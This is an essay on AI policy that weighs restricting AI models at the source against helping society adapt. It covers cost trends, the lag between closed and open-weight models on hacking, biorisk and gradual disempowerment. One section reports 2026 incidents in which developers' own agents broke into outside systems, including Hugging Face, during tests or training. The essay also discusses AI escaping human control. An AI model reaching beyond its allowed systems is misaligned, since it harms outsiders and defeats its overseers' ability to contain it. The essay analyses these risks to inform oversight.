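Limits at the source work best while few developers can build a dangerous model, because five companies are easier to watch than 5,000. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why the number of capable developers grows. Training a model to recognise images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computation needed for this task about every nine months. Together, these trends halve the cost every six and a half months, which would reduce it by just over 99% in four years, close to the actual fall.

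Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3 two years later for a tenth of the price, which implies a similar rate, with the cost halving about every seven months. If that continued, a capability that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in about four years. Bernardi and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that 29 organisations had already trained models with more computing power than GPT-3 used.

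Falling costs also help the leaders, because the same budget buys a better model every year. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect the biggest spenders to keep discovering dangerous abilities first, and think governments can manage the most severe risks by overseeing those few companies, at least for a time. Defenders can also benefit from the lead if they get the stronger model. But the lead matters less once performance reaches a ceiling. Voice cloning may be close to one, since a copy that already fools the speaker's mother has little room for improvement.

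Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, wrote *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) in reply to a proposal to keep dangerous AI from terrorists indefinitely. *Nonproliferation*, a term from nuclear arms control, here means keeping powerful AI in few hands, for example by tracking advanced chips and guarding model weights. Toner distinguishes limiting the most advanced models of the day from limiting a fixed capability, such as helping a beginner attack the power grid. A government can find the enormous computing clusters that the most advanced models require. But a fixed capability keeps getting cheaper, and a couple of years later it can often run on a gaming chip.

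She compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The limits would become more intrusive and less effective.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reach a similar conclusion in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to resemble earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, with large effects that arrive slowly and leave people in control. They argue that nonproliferation creates single points of failure. If a country's main defence is that few people have a capability, one leak can remove that defence. Bernardi and colleagues mention that Meta's Llama model appeared online a week after the company offered it to researchers on request.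 Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that if every product relies on the same few models, a flaw in one model exposes all its users, as happened in the 2000s when worms spread through computers running Windows.

Adaptation is also hard to carry out, because many more people have to act. A government can limit a model by dealing with one company, but protecting hospitals means reaching every hospital. Narayanan and Kapoor admit this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They call the American government's record on resilience underwhelming and blame decades of accumulated veto points and procedure. They argue that governments should get better at ordinary policymaking, which is reasonable, but improving it may take longer than the next capability takes to spread.

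### Who pays, and who can change their mind

Limits on a model usually affect honest users as well as criminals. Bernardi and colleagues call this the use-misuse tradeoff. For example, removing a model's knowledge of viruses may hinder a terrorist, but also hinders students and scientists who work on disease.

Narayanan and Kapoor think this problem has no technical solution, because a model often lacks the context that makes a request harmful. A persuasive email could be marketing or fraud, and the model that writes it lacks the information to distinguish them. A company's spam filter can check more, such as where the email came from and whether it links to a malicious website. They accept that training a model to refuse requests deters casual criminals, but want the main defences to be downstream of the model.

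Downstream defences can inconvenience honest people too. A one-day hold on bank transfers delays customers who need to pay for something urgently. But a bank knows its customers' habits, so it can limit the hold to unusual payments.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object that limits restrict companies that make useful tools, while the people who misuse those tools are responsible for the harm. This is true, but adaptation places the work on hospitals, schools and small businesses, which are not responsible either and may earn nothing from AI. A government could tax AI companies to fund hospitals' defences, so that hospitals would do the work and AI companies would pay for it. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest such taxes to support journalism and the arts.

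A government can lift a restriction that turns out to be unnecessary. The United States once restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and later executive decisions removed most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. But once a developer publishes an *open-weight model*, which anyone can download, run and modify, nobody can withdraw it. This difference is a good reason to delay publication when the danger is uncertain.

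Narayanan and Kapoor worry that restrictions may last longer than they should. Each new technology with dangerous uses could justify more control over what people build and publish. Their example is the surveillance powers the FBI gained after terrorists began to use dynamite. A sunset clause would reduce this risk, provided legislators properly reviewed the restriction before renewing it.

### Four months to prepare

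Instead of indefinite limits, Toner proposes making good use of the adaptation buffer, the period when only a few companies have a capability and everyone else can learn what criminals will soon be able to do. Her suggestions, many of which involve no AI, include educating the operators of power grids and water systems, stockpiling protective equipment and planning how to recover from a large cyberattack.

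The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight models roughly measures the buffer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the average lag since January 2026 at four months on an index that combines many tests, compared with its earlier estimate of three months. The lag varies by skill, and was about seven months on a test of spatial reasoning about IKEA furniture, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

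The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the hacking abilities of two leading open-weight models with those of older closed models. It reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on company networks, it matched a model released almost seven months earlier. One of these attacks had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had lagged closed ones by six to ten months.

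The true buffer could be longer. *How far behind are open models?* argues that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. If this applies to Epoch's index, the gap would be nearly eight months instead of four. UK AISI also warned that its result might not hold for the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026. A later joint test by the British and American institutes fits this warning. Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model, did better than GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

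It could also be shorter for some criminals, because they may get around a closed model's safeguards, or steal the model, before an open equivalent exists. Once there is an open equivalent, price is unlikely to delay them much. UK AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with a leading closed model from the previous winter, $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro.

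If defenders start work when a capability first appears in a leading model, the period of exposure is the time they need to install a defence minus the length of the buffer. The installation times below are invented.

| Situation | Installation | Buffer | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's average lag | 6 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| UK AISI's longest estimate | 6 months | 7 months | None |
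| Developers hold back open models for two more months | 6 months | 6 months | None |
| Defenders install faster | 4 months | 4 months | None |
| A hospital with few technical staff | 12 months | 4 months | 8 months |

Mitigation can close a two-month gap by lengthening the buffer, and adaptation can close it by shortening installation. Developers could also add one month to the buffer while defenders cut one month from installation. In every case, the hospital would remain exposed unless somebody helped it directly, because a buffer long enough for most organisations can still be too short for the slowest.

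Better forecasting has the same effect as a longer buffer, because a defender who knows two months in advance what the next models will be able to do can start preparing two months earlier. Toner supports both forecasting and short delays before open release. In 2025, she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help beginners make known viruses, because the companies' own tests suggested that their models were close to being able to do this.

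Defenders fall further behind when new threats arrive faster than they can build defences. Suppose leading models gain a new kind of attack every four months, each attack spreads four months later, and one team needs six months to build each defence. The team finishes the first defence two months late, the second four months late and the third six months late. Adding two months to the buffer before each attack spreads shortens every delay by two months, but the delays still grow. To stop this, a country needs either more teams or a slower rate of new attacks. The companies that develop the models would have to slow that rate, since holding back open releases only delays the spread of attacks.

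Toner acknowledges that she does not expect adaptation to be enough if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that limiting access may help in the short run and that testing models before release could give defenders more time. The disagreement with people who want a delay of a year or two is therefore fairly small, but it is much larger with those who want to keep a capability out of circulation indefinitely.

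### Harms too large to learn from

Societies have often adapted by suffering harm and learning from it. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* uses the example of road deaths, which began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. By then people had been driving for more than 60 years. Each crash was a tragedy for the people involved, but society survived it and could respond by passing a speed limit or redesigning a road.

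An engineered virus that killed millions would leave much less opportunity for this kind of learning. Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may favour attackers so heavily that defenders could not keep up even if they had a better model. They recommend that governments watch for AI capabilities that give attackers such an advantage and prepare ways to restrict their spread.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a biological attack needs much more than information. The attacker also needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skills that are hard to learn from a text. Governments can act at these points, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, and the same measures also work against attackers who do not use AI.

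Their reply is a good argument for screening but a weaker one against limits on the model. Suppose ten people want to make a dangerous virus, and each needs both an AI model's help and a DNA order. If screening alone has a 90% chance of stopping each person, there is a 65% chance that at least one gets through. If the model's safeguards independently have the same chance of stopping each person, that falls to about 10%, which is still far too high for such a harm. It returns to 65% when somebody publishes an equally capable model without safeguards. Because one success is enough, each layer matters even when the other is quite good.

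A further difficulty, raised by the journalist Derek Thompson and discussed in Narayanan and Kapoor's 2026 essay, is that AI models can develop abilities their developers did not expect, so nobody may know that a buffer has begun. Thompson thinks this justifies extraordinary government action, including stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) similarly argues that decisions about whether and how to release a model can directly affect risk, and that AI companies can change global security faster than governments can design rules.

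Narayanan and Kapoor answer that society has absorbed surprising tools before. Software that finds security flaws has been far better than unaided humans for years, and anyone can download it. Defenders gained more from it than attackers, partly because they had fuller access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the change was painful and that 15-year-olds brought down some of the internet's largest websites. The comparison works better for hacking than for biological viruses, because vaccinating a population takes much longer than installing a software fix, which a company can do overnight.

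The dispute is hardest to settle for an AI system that might escape human control altogether. Toner leaves this risk out of her argument because people have long dealt with criminals who have better tools, but have never dealt with machines more capable than themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that acts against its developer's or user's intentions) a "speculative risk" because further research might show that the true risk is zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 before more measurements settled the question. But astronomers could measure the asteroid without bringing it closer, while some evidence about advanced AI may come only from building it.

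The strategies also conflict directly over open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to cautiously encourage these models because they spread power and give more people access to defensive tools. They acknowledge that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and say policymakers should be ready to change course. However, a government that changes course can only stop future releases. One reader similarly objected to Toner that switching to nonproliferation later might be impossible.

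### Losing the ability to adapt

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* how AI could weaken adaptation itself. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they need people. A government needs citizens who work and pay taxes, and a company needs staff and customers. About 60% of American national income goes to workers, and consumers account for around 70% of spending.

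If AI can do most work better and more cheaply than people, this dependence weakens. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose business to one that does not. This can happen even if no AI seeks power and no single step looks alarming. The economy could keep growing while people lose their influence over what it produces.

The obvious adaptation is for the government to tax AI companies and pay people who have lost their wages. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this could replace lost income but weaken citizens' influence over the government. People would depend on the state for their income, and the state would no longer depend on their taxes, so it could ignore their votes without losing much revenue. Similarly, giving the state power to protect people from manipulative AI content would give it more control over what they see.

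Adaptation depends on officials who notice a problem, voters who can demand a response and institutions that carry it out. If all three weakened together, a society would lose the capacity to adapt just when it most needed to.

Most of the measures Kulveit and colleagues suggest are forms of adaptation, such as requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenues and measuring how many major company decisions AI makes. The researchers also consider limits on what AI may do or own, but expect these to be mostly stopgaps, because the more money a limit costs companies, the more reason they have to evade it. Countries that limit AI could also lose power to countries that do not. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual human disempowerment.

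The argument rests on reasoning about incentives, and there is little direct evidence for it. Oil-rich states provide some support, since many of them depend little on taxing their citizens and give them little say in government. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it remained one. This suggests that strong institutions may survive even when the government's income no longer depends on its citizens' work, although the comparison is limited because Norwegians still had jobs.

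*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two such scenarios, including this one, points out that they assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. If that process caused mass unemployment or political conflict, AI's progress might not be smooth. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control, because organisations adopt AI slowly and give a system important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. They take inequality and the concentration of power seriously, but think these are unlikely to threaten human existence. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts that they are probably closer to right about jobs over the next decade, but thinks AI could still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology.

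Even if the worst outcome is unlikely, Kulveit and colleagues give a good reason to adapt early, while institutions such as welfare offices still employ people who can decide claims without AI.

### Harm before a model spreads

The buffer works only when harm comes from people who get a capability after its developer does. It did not apply to the 2026 incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's own models reached outside systems, because those happened during tests or training and no criminal had to obtain a model.

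By the earlier calculation, the buffer was zero. An organisation that needed six months to install a defence against these agents would have been exposed for all six. Neither holding back open-weight models nor restricting who could buy access would have helped. Only the developers could have prevented the harm before it began, by isolating the agents properly, monitoring them and stopping them.

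The incidents are therefore evidence for mitigation during development. They also challenge Narayanan and Kapoor's view that a system has to prove itself in less important settings before anyone trusts it with important ones, because testing is such a setting and these tests harmed outsiders. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that they predicted how the companies would respond, since both paused some of their work and strengthened their controls. That reply is fair for break-ins, which a company can recover from, but it would not hold for a harm that was irreversible the first time it happened.

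Adaptation was still useful. Hugging Face had announced the break-in before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, so the victim's monitoring worked sooner than the developer's. Defences like this don't require a buffer, because they work against many kinds of intruder and can be in place before anyone knows what the next model will do. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend several such measures, including early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, which they say help however AI develops.

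### How far the climate comparison holds

Bernardi and colleagues borrowed their distinction from climate policy, and some lessons from that field also apply to AI. Cutting emissions does not protect a town from the warming that has already happened, just as a new safeguard does not protect anyone from a voice-cloning tool that criminals already have. Adaptation also has limits. A sea wall can protect a city from flooding, but it can't keep warm water away from a coral reef. A society that lost control of its most powerful AI systems might also be unable to adapt. In both cases, the effects of delay can be hard to undo, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries and copies of a published model stay on people's computers.

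Climate change gives people much more time to adapt than AI does. Sea level rises by a few millimetres a year, so a city can spend a decade planning a sea wall. Defenders against AI-enabled hacking may have four to seven months to prepare. Climate policy has also had decades to develop shared measurements, while researchers still disagree by a factor of two about how far open AI models lag behind closed ones.

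Another difference from building a sea wall is that criminals change their methods in response to defences. When banks started to check unusual transfers, a fraudster could ask for cash and send a courier, as happened to David Hutton. An adaptation that worked last year may therefore need replacing even if AI has not improved.

Limiting AI at its source can make adaptation harder, because defenders also use AI. Restricting AI models may take away the tools that hospitals need to find flaws in their software, unless the restriction gives defenders access first, as OpenAI is trying to do with Daybreak. Climate policy rarely has this problem. Cutting emissions nearly always makes adaptation easier, and a country that burns less coal can still build sea walls.

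### Which mix for which risk

Adaptation protects better when a capability is already widespread, when victims can recover and when defenders can learn from repeated attacks. Limiting AI at its source protects better when one failure could be catastrophic or when the developer's own system causes the harm. Most risks call for both, and the table gives the mix that these arguments support. Nobody has tested the mixes against one another, so the table reflects a judgement about the arguments.

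| Risk | What matters most | Mix |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud with cloned voices | The tools are widespread, and banks can sometimes recover the money | Mostly adaptation, such as payment delays and refunds, with consent checks to deter casual criminals |
| Hacking of hospitals, banks and power grids | Attackers and defenders use the same abilities, and the buffer is a few months | Both: early access for defenders, a delay before open release, and direct help for organisations that are slow to install fixes |
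| Engineered viruses | One success could kill millions, and vaccines take time | Strict limits on the relevant abilities for as long as they work, plus DNA screening, disease monitoring and protective equipment |
| Agents that reach outside systems during testing or training | There is no buffer, and the developer controls the agent | Mostly mitigation, such as isolation and monitoring, with general security and fast incident reports as a second line |
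| Sudden loss of control to highly capable AI | A society may get no second attempt, though experts dispute how likely this is | Mitigation first, including slower development if tests cannot show that a system is safe |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Institutions may weaken before people notice | Early adaptation, such as human oversight and measures of AI's role in decisions, with limits on AI to gain time |
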